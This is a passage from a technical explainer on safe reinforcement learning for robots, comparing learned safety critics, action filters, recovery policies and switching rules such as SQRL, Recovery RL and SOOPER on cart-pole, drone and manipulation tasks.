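| −2 newtons | 15% | 0.04 | 60% | 18% |
| +1 newton | 30% | 0.11 | 0 | 35% |
| +4 newtons | 30% | 0.18 | 0 | 35% |
| +8 newtons | 15% | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The average risk of the chosen push is 0.14 without a filter, 0.11 with a limit of 0.2 and 0.03 with a limit of 0.05. The lower limit leaves only pushes to the left, so the cart slows down and may never reach the goal.

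Closer to the end of the track, the five risks might range from 0.26 to 0.70. No push would pass at either limit, so the agent would take the least risky one, at 0.26. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

The discount and the limit determine how early the filter reacts. With SQRL's default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a limit of 0.1, it rejects an action that leads to certain failure in six steps but accepts one that leads to it in seven.

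### SQRL's two phases

During pretraining, the policy learns an easier or safer version of the task with soft actor-critic. This algorithm rewards randomness as well as success, so the agent tries varied actions, including unsafe ones. Periodically, the agent runs a few episodes with the filter on, and the critic learns from a small buffer of these recent episodes. In these episodes, the agent prefers actions whose risk is just below the limit, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues also tune the limit and the discount in this phase, because trying different values in the new task would be unsafe.

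In the new task, the policy starts as a copy of the pretrained one and then learns from the new reward. The agent samples several actions at each step and filters them as above. The critic also influences the policy's training, because the policy maximises

$$r_{\text{target}}(s,a) + \nu\,\big(\epsilon - Q_f(s,a)\big)$$

plus the usual bonus for randomness. Here $\epsilon$ is the risk limit and $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. This term encourages the policy to propose actions that will pass, so it depends less on the filter to correct it. The published algorithm for this phase updates the policy and the multipliers but leaves the critic unchanged.

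### Whose next action the critic assumes

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose that after a gentle push to the cart, the next action has a risk of 0.02 if the filtered policy chooses it and 0.6 if an untrained policy does. With a discount of 0.7, the push itself has an estimated risk of 0.014 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. If half the recorded continuations come from each policy, the critic learns an average of about 0.22. A filter with a limit of 0.1 would then reject the push because of mistakes that the filtered policy would not make.

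Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on filtered episodes because a buffer of all the agent's experience would include its random behaviour from the start of training, which would make even careful actions look dangerous.

Their implementation departs from this principle by sampling the next action from the unfiltered policy when it calculates the critic's training target, because early in training the critic is so pessimistic that its filter would reject most safe actions. The finished critic may therefore still overestimate the risk to a filtered agent. In an ablation with a walking robot, training the critic online led to fewer falls in pretraining and a much higher reward in the new task, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to less pessimism.

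Removing all reckless data would cause the opposite problem, described earlier. A critic trained only on a safety policy's behaviour has seen few of the actions that a task policy will propose. For this reason, *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter and a task policy together, keeps old unsafe transitions in its replay buffer. An off-policy critic can learn from these transitions without assuming that the old policy will continue, because it combines the recorded next state with a next action from a separate backup policy.

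### Lava pits, a faster walk and a rotating cube

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with ordinary soft actor-critic and four methods designed for safety or risk in three simulated environments. They gave every method the same pretraining and the same new task.

In the simplest environment, an agent moves across a plane while random noise disturbs its actions. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and a longer route avoids the pits. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent. In a separate test with stronger noise, the agent took the long route when the limit was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. A higher limit makes the agent react later as well as accept more risk. With the discount of 0.65 that Srinivasan and colleagues list for this environment, raising the limit from 0.05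 to 0.2 cuts the warning of a certain failure from six steps to three.

The next environment used Minitaur, a four-legged robot that learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second in pretraining and then had to reach 0.4 without falling. With SQRL it fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, roughly a third of the rate with unfiltered soft actor-critic. In another test, the speed stayed at 0.3 metres per second and the friction under the robot's feet rose by 25 per cent. Srinivasan and colleagues say that SQRL worked there too, but they don't give a fall rate. The friction change was also small compared with the tenfold and larger changes that Held and colleagues made to a robot's masses and damping.

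The filter was less successful with a simulated five-fingered hand. In pretraining, the hand rotated a cube a quarter turn in one of four directions, and the new task added an eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but unfiltered soft actor-critic was better at reaching the target orientation. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filtered policy as overly cautious. A critic trained on quarter turns may well overestimate the danger of the movements a larger turn requires.

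These early results are encouraging for learning a harder version of a familiar task. But each new policy started from a pretrained one that could already walk or turn the cube, so the results provide little evidence about learning an unrelated task.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, under four assumptions, every policy the agent uses while learning the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$:

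- **Accuracy.** The critic gives the true risk of every state and action the agent has experienced.
- **Minimum probability.** An action either cannot cause failure on the next step or does so with a probability greater than $\epsilon$.
- **Coverage.** The pretraining data include all the states and actions that occur in the new task.
- **A safe action.** In every state that has not failed, some action can lead to another state that has not failed.

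The proof relies on the filter catching the last action before a failure. If an action could lead directly to failure, its probability of doing so would be greater than $\epsilon$, an accurate critic would report this, and the filter would remove the action. The agent would still have a safe action to take. (Because the critic discounts even the next step, the minimum probability should strictly be $\epsilon/\gamma$, or about 0.14 with the default settings.)

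The minimum-probability assumption excludes small risks that accumulate. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor has a 1 per cent chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. With a discount of 0.7, the critic's correct estimate is 0.023, which is below a limit of 0.05, so every action passes. But the robot has a more than 99 per cent chance of falling during a 500-step episode.

The safe-action assumption is false for the cart even before the task changes. In some states, the pole will cross 12 degrees on the next step whichever way the cart is pushed. A critic that detects the danger early enough may keep the cart out of these states, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

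A changed task is likely to violate the coverage assumption first, since a new goal alone can take the cart into unfamiliar states. New dynamics also violate the accuracy assumption in familiar states. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further work on unfamiliar inputs to the critic.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

SQRL can choose only among the actions its task policy proposes. If all five proposed pushes are dangerous, it takes the least dangerous one, even if a much safer push exists. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a separate recovery policy, trained to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. The task policy proposes one action, and if that action's estimated risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy can then optimise the reward with no safety term in its objective.

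The handover to the recovery policy complicates learning. If the task policy proposes a push of +8 and the recovery policy replaces it with −6, the cart slows down. If the agent stores the executed push, the task policy learns about −6 but not about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing +8. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed push with the observed result, so the policy learns that proposing +8 slows the cart down when this filter is in place. In their ablation on one task, the agent rarely succeeded without this relabelling.

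*FAITH* also updates its task policy using the proposed actions. *Failure-Aware RL* uses a world model to predict costs over the next few steps. If they are too high, it hands control to a recovery policy and trains the task policy on the recovery action rather than the proposed one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded failures. For navigation, they placed the agent in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a gripper must lift one block without toppling others, they added noise to the gripper's movements when it was close to the blocks. That dataset had 20,000 transitions, of which only 363 contained a violation. The method still performed well with 1,000 transitions but much worse with fewer.

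The performance measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. In six simulated environments, with ten random seeds each, the method with a recovery policy had a ratio 2 to 20 times better than that of the next-best method. SQRL, one of the methods compared, used the same pretrained critic, so the results favour a recovery policy over filtering the task policy's own proposals. However, the ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. With 100 successes, it is about 50 after one violation and 25 after three.

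On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times better than the next-best method's. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method only three times in this experiment, and compared theirs with an unconstrained policy and a Lagrangian one.

The ablations on the block-lifting task support learning about danger beforehand. Performance was much worse without pretraining, and freezing the critic and recovery policy during the new task reduced it only slightly. But the recorded failures came from the same environment as the new task, with the same physics and definition of failure. Moving from data collected without a task to a task in the same environment is easier than transferring to a different environment.

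They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block-lifting task, it was in control for 95 to 98 per cent of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy had not prevented the failure. On the physical robot, it was never in control, so the critic had not flagged the danger before any of the violations.

In this analysis, a late warning would count as a failure of the recovery policy, and the warnings were probably short. With the discounts and limits that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose, the recovery policy takes over between two and eight steps before a certain failure, depending on the environment. A higher discount would give more warning, but in their plots, setting it too high spread the estimated danger over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

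### Making unfamiliar actions look riskier

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately make the critic overestimate risk. They add a term to its usual prediction error:

$$\kappa\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\big[Q_f(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_f(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Training minimises the total, so this term lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. If the policy behaves as it did in the recordings, the two averages cancel. If it starts to propose unfamiliar actions, their estimated risk goes up. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of this effect, but values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance.

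The filter samples up to 100 actions and takes the least risky one if none passes. After each round of training, its limit is reset to $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$, where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure in an episode and $\hat{V}$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat{V} = 0.01$, the limit is 0.0002. If $\hat{V}$ reaches 0.03, the limit drops to zero, so almost no action passes and the agent keeps taking the least risky one it has sampled.

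Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, with four random seeds. It had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Some failures occurred even when the permitted probability was zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first. The failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

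Each agent learned within a single task, so these experiments don't test transfer. The closest is a trial with a simulated car, where supplying 1,000 labelled transitions before training reduced failures further. The extra term would give only partial protection in a new task because it applies to states in the replay buffer. It can raise the estimated risk of an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, but it doesn't directly change the estimates for a state the agent has never visited. A critic frozen after pretraining is also conservative about the old policy's actions, which may differ from those the new policy proposes.

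### One filter for many tasks

More recently, researchers have tried to build filters that don't depend on a particular task. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a policy trained for safety and task performance together becomes specific to that task, so they designed their camera-based filter to work with any task policy. Other experiments have changed the policy being filtered, the task, the robot's body and the rule the robot must follow.

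*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) applies the same filter to different combinations of three route planners and three walking policies on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The tests, in simulation and on the real robot, include unfamiliar obstacles and terrain. The filter corrects the robot's commanded velocity and leaves the leg movements to the walking policy, which probably makes the filter easier to reuse.

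*CrossSafe* trains one filter for five manipulation tasks on four robot bodies and tests it on a fifth body. The filter lowered the rate of safety failures in 19 of 25 combinations of task and unfamiliar body, compared with 21 of 25 for familiar bodies. On unfamiliar bodies, the rate fell by an average of 14.3 percentage points, and the filter intervened in only 9.2 per cent of control steps.

The hardest case was a robot with seven joints per arm, after training only on arms with six. The filter raised task success from 40.4 to 45.2 per cent and reduced safety failures from 66.0 to 60.4 per cent, which is still too high for the robot to be safe.

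*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets a user describe in words what the robot must avoid, such as touching certain objects, and uses a single critic to evaluate actions against that description. The method is meant to enforce only the stated rule and to handle rules that were not used in training.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal features of a large robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. It uses successful and failed runs for training and tests the detector on new tasks. If the detector predicts that the robot will fail at its task, the robot can stop or ask for help, but the detector doesn't choose a safer action.

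A filter that switches straight to a fallback action can change the robot's movement suddenly, so some recent filters intervene more gently. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that picks the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, with a parameter for how strongly it intervenes near the boundary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for such an action with a fixed number of gradient steps and uses a fallback policy if the search fails. It learns the critic and the fallback first, then trains each task policy with the same filter that the robot will use after deployment, so the policy can learn strategies that seldom trigger the filter.

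*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that training with a filter doesn't have to lower the performance a policy eventually reaches. The result with the cube is consistent with this, since the inaccurate filter there may have removed useful actions. In simulated driving tasks, a learned critic reduced violations substantially but had no formal guarantee. A filter that instead checked each action by simulating the fallback had a guarantee because a car is safe once it has stopped, but the cart and pole have no such resting state.

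The strongest evidence against freezing a filter comes from robots that handle soft objects. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compares a filter frozen after offline training to one that keeps adapting during use. The table gives the percentage of safe runs.

| Task | No filter | Fixed filter | Adapting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
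| Transporting | 57.8% | 18.2% | 80.2% |
| Gathering | 45.5% | 27.3% | 63.6% |

The frozen filter was worse than no filter. The paper concludes that a filter must adapt to the current policy and the environment's dynamics. In Recovery RL, by contrast, freezing the critic and recovery policy did little harm, perhaps because their training data came from the same environment the agent then worked in. A designer who expects different dynamics should compare the frozen filter with no filter before relying on it. Adapting the filter is an option only if the agent can collect the new data without too many failures.

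## Switching to a pretrained safety policy during new learning

A filter usually corrects one action at a time, but escaping some dangers takes many steps. If the pole is leaning and the cart is moving fast, the safety policy may need dozens of coordinated pushes to steady the pole, and a learner that regained control after each push could undo the progress. An alternative is to let the safety policy keep control for longer. A new policy explores and learns the task while the safety policy stays frozen, and a rule based on the safety critic selects which one acts at each step.

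Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested this arrangement on the cart and the drone. Their new policy starts with random weights, whereas SQRL's started as a copy of the pretrained one. The new policy receives the state and a goal, such as a position for the cart. The safety policy receives only the state, so in principle it can protect the agent whatever the goal.

### Measuring risk as time to safety

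The switching rule needs an estimate of how well the safety policy could keep the agent out of danger after a given action. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compare three such measures, called time, constraint and time-constraint.

The time measure is the number of steps the safety policy needs to reach the safe set. The return critics don't predict this number directly, but inverting the earlier formula for the discounted return, $G = \gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, gives the number of steps $T$:

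$$T = \frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma)\,G\big)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a return of 38.1 converts to 96 steps. The method converts each atom to steps separately, then averages the slowest tenth, or the two or three worst of each critic's 25 atoms. Averaging the returns first would make recoveries look faster. In the earlier example, the three slowest recoveries took 31, 48 and 96 steps. Their average return converts to 54.7 steps, whereas their average time is 58.3.

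The conversion assumes that the policy stays in the safe set once it gets there. If the pole stays balanced for 100 steps and then falls, the return is 63.4, which converts to a fairly quick recovery of 45 steps even though the pole is certain to fall. Discounting causes this error, as it did for critics that predict the chance of failing.

The constraint measure is the average of the worst tenth of the reachability critics' atoms. Its thresholds are negative margins, such as −0.1, instead of step counts.

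The time-constraint measure combines the two. With $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$ for the two tail averages, it is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 500 & \text{if } \hat{R}(s,a) > -0.1 \\ \hat{T}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a risk of 500 exceeds any threshold a designer would choose. For the cart, a margin of −0.1 corresponds to a position 2.16 units from the centre or a lean of about 21 degrees. If the predicted path exceeds either limit, the safety policy takes over, even if it could reach the safe set quickly.

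### Two thresholds and a flag

The rule keeps a flag that is up while the safety policy is in control. At every step, both policies propose an action, and the rule updates the flag in two ways:

- It raises the flag if the risk of the safety policy's own action is above an upper threshold.
- It lowers the flag if the risk of the new policy's action is no higher than a lower threshold, unless the condition for raising it also holds.

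The slowest tenth of the ten recovery times used earlier averages 96 steps. With an upper threshold of 70 steps, the safety policy takes over. Averaging the slowest three tenths instead would give 58.3 steps, and the new policy would keep control. The critic's predictions are the same in both cases, so the difference in which policy acts comes only from the choice of tail fraction.

The table shows the rule applied over six steps with three pairs of thresholds, with the upper threshold listed first in each pair. For simplicity, the risks are the same in each case, although in practice they would depend on which policy had acted before.

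| Step | Risk of safety policy's action | Risk of new policy's action | Thresholds 70 and 30 | Thresholds 70 and 70 | Thresholds 30 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 44 | New | New | Safety |
| 2 | 66 | 79 | New | New | Safety |
| 3 | 96 | 101 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| 4 | 62 | 68 | Safety | New | Safety |
| 5 | 35 | 38 | Safety | New | Safety |
| 6 | 24 | 28 | New | New | New |

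With thresholds of 70 and 30, the safety policy keeps control until the agent is well away from danger. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose unequal thresholds because they trusted the new policy less than the safety policy.

At step 2, the new policy acts even though its action has a risk of 79, because while the flag is down, the rule checks only whether the safety policy could still handle the current state. One push rarely changes a cart's situation much, and the rule can respond at the next step. On a machine where a single action can do serious damage, a designer would want to check the proposed action too.

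### Learning from data that two policies produced

The agent stores every transition in one replay buffer, whichever policy chose the action. The untrained policy soon leads the agent into danger, so the safety policy produces most of the early data. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues hope that the new policy can learn from these transitions, because the two policies' aims sometimes coincide. Holding the cart at a goal, for example, also requires keeping the pole upright.

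Two techniques make this possible. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed attempt with a goal that the agent did reach, so a cart that stopped at the wrong mark still provides an example of how to reach that mark. The second technique addresses overestimation in off-policy learning. The new policy's critics may overestimate actions that the safety policy rarely took, because few transitions include those actions. The method therefore trains many critics, 50 for the cart and 10 for the drone, and uses the lowest estimate in each training target.

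Mixed data cause more trouble for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose every action. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that an unbiased update is still possible if a fixed recovery policy takes over in a fixed set of states. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the states in which the new policy acts and $r(\tau)$ the return of the whole run. The gradient is

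$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{M}]\;\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big]$$

The indicator removes the recovery policy's actions from the sum, because changing the new policy's weights doesn't change how the recovery policy acts. The rewards during recovery still count, so the new policy learns whether triggering a recovery was worthwhile. The usual correction for off-policy data divides by the probability density of each action, but a recovery policy that always takes the same action in a given state has no such density.

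The theorem doesn't directly cover the rule with the flag, because under that rule the takeover also depends on earlier steps and on the action the new policy proposes. But it is relevant to *Failure-Aware RL*, which fine-tunes its task policy with PPO on both task and recovery transitions, so its updates are probably biased in the way that Daneshmand and colleagues describe.

In simulated locomotion with ten random seeds per robot, *SafeExplorer* had 21 to 255 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO, with similar or better final reward. These figures assume that a good recovery controller already exists. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the controller was poor, and 8.7 per cent of its interventions ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues still report 43 times fewer falls than with PPO. With a controller this unreliable, a designer also needs to limit how often the new policy requires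 intervention.

### Results on the cart and the drone

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four safety policies for the cart and three for the drone, and used each in three runs of new learning. This gave 12 cart runs of 500,000 steps and nine drone runs of 1 million steps. For comparison, they trained an ordinary goal-seeking agent without protection, using soft actor-critic and hindsight experience replay. A mistake is leaving the permitted range of positions or angles, which ends the episode.

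| | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Most mistakes in any protected run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest mistakes in any protected run | 0 | 0 |
| Goal success with protection | About 70% | Close to the unprotected agent's, but more variable |
| Goal success without protection | About 98% | Not given as a number |

The plots show the unprotected agent making hundreds of mistakes on both machines. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, each cart run had at least 1,000 episodes, so the worst cart run failed in at most 2.7 per cent of them, and the worst drone run in at most 0.35 per cent. This is a large improvement for policies that started from random weights on machines that fall or crash if they do nothing.

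However, the unprotected agent's only reason to avoid mistakes was that they ended the episode, and the experiments did not include SQRL, Recovery RL or any other safe method. The results therefore show that the switching rule works much better than no protection, but not that it works better than a filter.

In these experiments, the goals changed between pretraining and new learning, but the dynamics did not. Both phases used the same simulated cart and drone with the same limits, and the starting states were easier during new learning. The results are therefore evidence of transfer to new goals, but they provide little evidence about whether the policy would transfer to different dynamics, such as a heavier pole or wind.

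### What protection costs in coverage

The cart's success rate fell from 98 to 70 per cent largely because some goals lie near the ends of the track. In a separate test, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues started the cart at different positions and measured its success for each combination of start and goal. Success was lower when the start or the goal was close to an end. If the cart started too close to an end, the safety policy kept control for most of the episode.

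The time-constraint measure may be one reason why protection reduced the cart's coverage more than the drone's. The cart's goals extend to 2.16 units from the centre, exactly where the measure forces a switch, while the drone's extend to 2.6 metres horizontally, short of its switching line at 2.7 metres. If the cart failed only on the outermost goals, those would be the ones more than about 1.5 units from the centre. The failures are probably more spread out, since switching also delays the cart on its way to easier goals.

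Changing the thresholds shifts the balance between safety and coverage. With both thresholds at 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals, but Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues describe its safety as catastrophic. Thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise.

For the drone, unequal thresholds had the opposite effect. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried pairs of 10 and 10, 20 and 20, and 20 and 10. The equal pairs were safer, while the unequal pair seemed to make the drone much less stable. They don't explain why the drone and the cart differed, so a designer can't use these results to choose thresholds for a new machine. Testing several pairs in the new task would defeat the purpose, because the cart had to make many mistakes before 70 and 70 proved to be a bad choice. It would be safer to choose the thresholds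 in the simulator, with an untrained policy standing in for the future learner.

The ablations also compared the three risk measures, and the constraint measure alone performed catastrophically on the cart. The other variants used the reachability critics in pretraining, in the switching rule, in both or in neither.

- For the cart, using them in both places gave the fewest mistakes and the best coverage. Using them only in the switching rule did badly on both counts.
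- For the drone, using them only in the switching rule gave the fewest mistakes, at most 7, but the worst coverage. Using them only in pretraining was the least safe choice.
- Using them in both places led to at most 10 mistakes with the drone and much better coverage than using them only in the switching rule.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues recommend using the critics in both places as the default. The figures of 27 and 7 mistakes come from the safest variant for each machine, chosen after the results were known. With the default, the figures would be 27 and 10, only slightly worse.

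### Switches that came too late

The number of mistakes depended heavily on which of the four pretrained cart policies was in use, from none with the best to more than 25 with the worst. Runs that share a safety policy also share its weaknesses, so the 12 cart runs are closer to four independent tests of the method than to 12.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined recordings of the failed episodes to find the cause. With thresholds of 70 and 30, the safety policy was in control when each cart mistake occurred. The rule had detected the danger and switched, but too late for the safety policy to recover. The recordings don't show whether the state was no longer viable at the switch or whether a better policy could still have recovered.

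Before a typical mistake, the critics' disagreement rose and fell as control passed between the policies. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the new policy pursues its own goal and so enters states the safety policy rarely visited in pretraining.

The switching rule averages the critics' estimates, which discards this warning. Suppose four critics estimate a tail recovery time of 40 steps and one estimates 150. The average is 62, below the threshold of 70, so the new policy continues. Adding one standard deviation, which is 44 steps, would raise the estimate to 106 and trigger a switch. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using the critics' disagreement in the rule and fine-tuning the safety policy during new learning, but they tested neither.

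Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested a similar rule on robot arms. Their critic estimates the probability of a future violation and, in the same calculation, its own epistemic uncertainty. It does this by predicting three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which the uncertainty follows:

$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha - 1)}$$

$\nu$ represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.05 when $\nu$ is 10 and 1 when $\nu$ is 0.5. A recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit. When the arm was inserting a USB connector, the limits were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with a predicted risk of 0.2 would therefore go ahead if $\nu$ were 10 but trigger the recovery policy if $\nu$ were 0.5. Shithil and Liu set the limits before learning began, using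 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

They trained the recovery policy on human demonstrations of how to get out of trouble, and kept it fixed while comparing switching to it based on risk alone with switching based on risk or uncertainty. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training and the success rate of the final policy.

| Task | Risk only: unsafe events | Risk or uncertainty: unsafe events | Risk only: success | Risk or uncertainty: success |
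|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
| Moving a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |
| Inserting a USB connector (real arm) | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |

The improvement seems to come from the uncertainty test rather than from the new critic in general. When risk alone triggered the switch to the safety policy, the new critic did no better in the two simulated tasks than an SQRL-style critic with the same recovery policy. The SQRL-style critic had 220 and 358 unsafe events. The result on the real arm is encouraging, though it rests on three training runs of three hours each.

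Uncertainty estimates can miss unfamiliar dangers. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged cables around the USB slot, the critic detected 57 per cent of unsafe attempts, compared with 82 per cent in familiar conditions. They offer no guarantee against violations and note that early in training, control may switch repeatedly between policies when the system is close to failure.

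### SOOPER's running budget

SOOPER, short for "safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL", uses a different switching rule and comes with a proof. Wendl and colleagues start with a conservative *prior policy*, their name for the safety policy. They also learn a model of the dynamics from all the data collected so far. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty, $\sigma_n$, where $n$ is the episode. In practice, the model is an ensemble of neural networks, and $\sigma_n$ is the spread of their predictions.

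The safety critic estimates the cost of taking an action and then following the prior policy, with an added penalty wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\hat{C}_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[k_0 + \gamma k_1 + \gamma^2 k_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad k_i = c(s_i,a_i) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_i,a_i)\|$$

Here $k_i$ is the penalised cost $i$ steps later, and the expectation is over the model's predictions from $s$ and $a$. With a large enough $\lambda$, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst dynamics consistent with the data. Wendl and colleagues use the penalty because searching through all those possible dynamics would be impractical.

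During an episode, the agent keeps a running total of the discounted cost so far, $c_{<t}$. The new policy may take its proposed action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \hat{C}_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has accumulated a discounted cost of 4 after 50 steps. A cost predicted from this point on counts for $0.99^{50} = 0.605$ of its value. The table shows three versions of the same decision, in which the model predicts that following the prior after the proposed action would cost 6.

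| Situation | Uncertainty penalty | Cost so far plus predicted cost | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 3 | 4 + 0.605 × 9 = 9.4 | New policy |
| Unfamiliar state | 5 | 4 + 0.605 × 11 = 10.7 | Prior policy |
| Unfamiliar state, with only 2 spent so far | 5 | 2 + 0.605 × 11 = 8.7 | New policy |

If later data reduce the penalty in the unfamiliar state from 5 to 3, the new policy may act there even after using 4 of its budget. The new policy can therefore explore a larger region as the model improves.

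Once the prior policy takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The safety proof depends on this because the critic's estimate assumes that the agent follows the prior from then on. If the new policy took control again, it could incur costs that the estimate doesn't include.

The new policy trains mostly inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would trigger, and the agent receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 50 from some state and a safe alternative would earn 80, the agent has a reason to avoid the switch. Wendl and colleagues also add a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so that the agent collects the data it needs to enter new regions.

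They tested this design by removing the early endings in two tasks, swinging up a pole and driving a race car. The new policy then had no signal that its actions would trigger the prior, and it kept incurring high costs during training. With the endings in place, the agent used the prior less often as training went on.

### What the proof guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the *regret*, which is the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ times a term that reflects how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If that term grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero.

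The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances add Gaussian noise with a fixed variance to the next state.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions that the model can learn from limited data, and a bound on their complexity is known.
- The model is calibrated, so the true dynamics stay within its stated error range for every state and action.
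- The prior policy meets the budget under all the dynamics that the agent considers possible at the start.

The last assumption moves much of the difficulty to pretraining. If the agent's initial range of dynamics is too narrow, the prior may be unsafe in the real world, and the switching rule would then switch to an unsafe policy. If the range is very wide, it may be impossible to find a prior that meets the budget for all the dynamics in it.

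The proof supports the design of the rule, but evidence that a particular implementation is safe has to come from tests, because there is no proof that the error ranges from an ensemble of neural networks are correct. The theoretical value of $\lambda$ contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and another factor that grows with the number of state variables. In experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that higher values made the agent meet its budget more reliably, while lower values gave better performance.

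Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to expected cost, so rare disasters are possible. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on individual states for future work.

### Changed dynamics and a real race car

Unlike the experiments with the flag, the tests of SOOPER changed the dynamics between pretraining and new learning. Wendl and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including walking robots and navigation among hazards. They altered properties such as pole or torso length, motor strength and ground friction. For a simulated race car, they pretrained on a simple model that left out how the tyres interact with the ground, then continued learning on one that included this interaction.

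SOOPER was the only method that stayed within its budget throughout training in all five tasks, over five random seeds. The others were two standard methods for constrained problems and SAILR, an earlier method that also falls back on a backup policy. All of them started from the same prior policy. Whenever another method stayed within budget, SOOPER performed at least as well.

Two details affect how strong this evidence is. The prior policies came from a method that randomises the simulator's physics and penalises actions whose results vary, so pretraining had already prepared them for changed dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also measured cost as an average over 128 runs, which matches the constraint but could hide a few runs with very high cost.

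Wendl and colleagues also tested the limits of the assumptions. In one test, they added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. This noise was absent from pretraining, and it violates the assumption about Gaussian disturbances because it enters through the dynamics instead of being added to the next state. SOOPER still met its budget. It also met its budget in a pole-balancing task that used only camera images and in a navigation task with a prior trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

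A good pretrained policy can help a robot learn a new task as well as prevent accidents. In a navigation task, the target's radius shrank from 0.3 to 0.15 after pretraining, which made it harder to find. SOOPER used the old policy both as a starting point for the new one and as a fallback. A version of SAILR started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking manoeuvre as its fallback. It also kept the robot within its safety budget, but learned more slowly. Versions that trained the new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when the old policy was available as a fallback.

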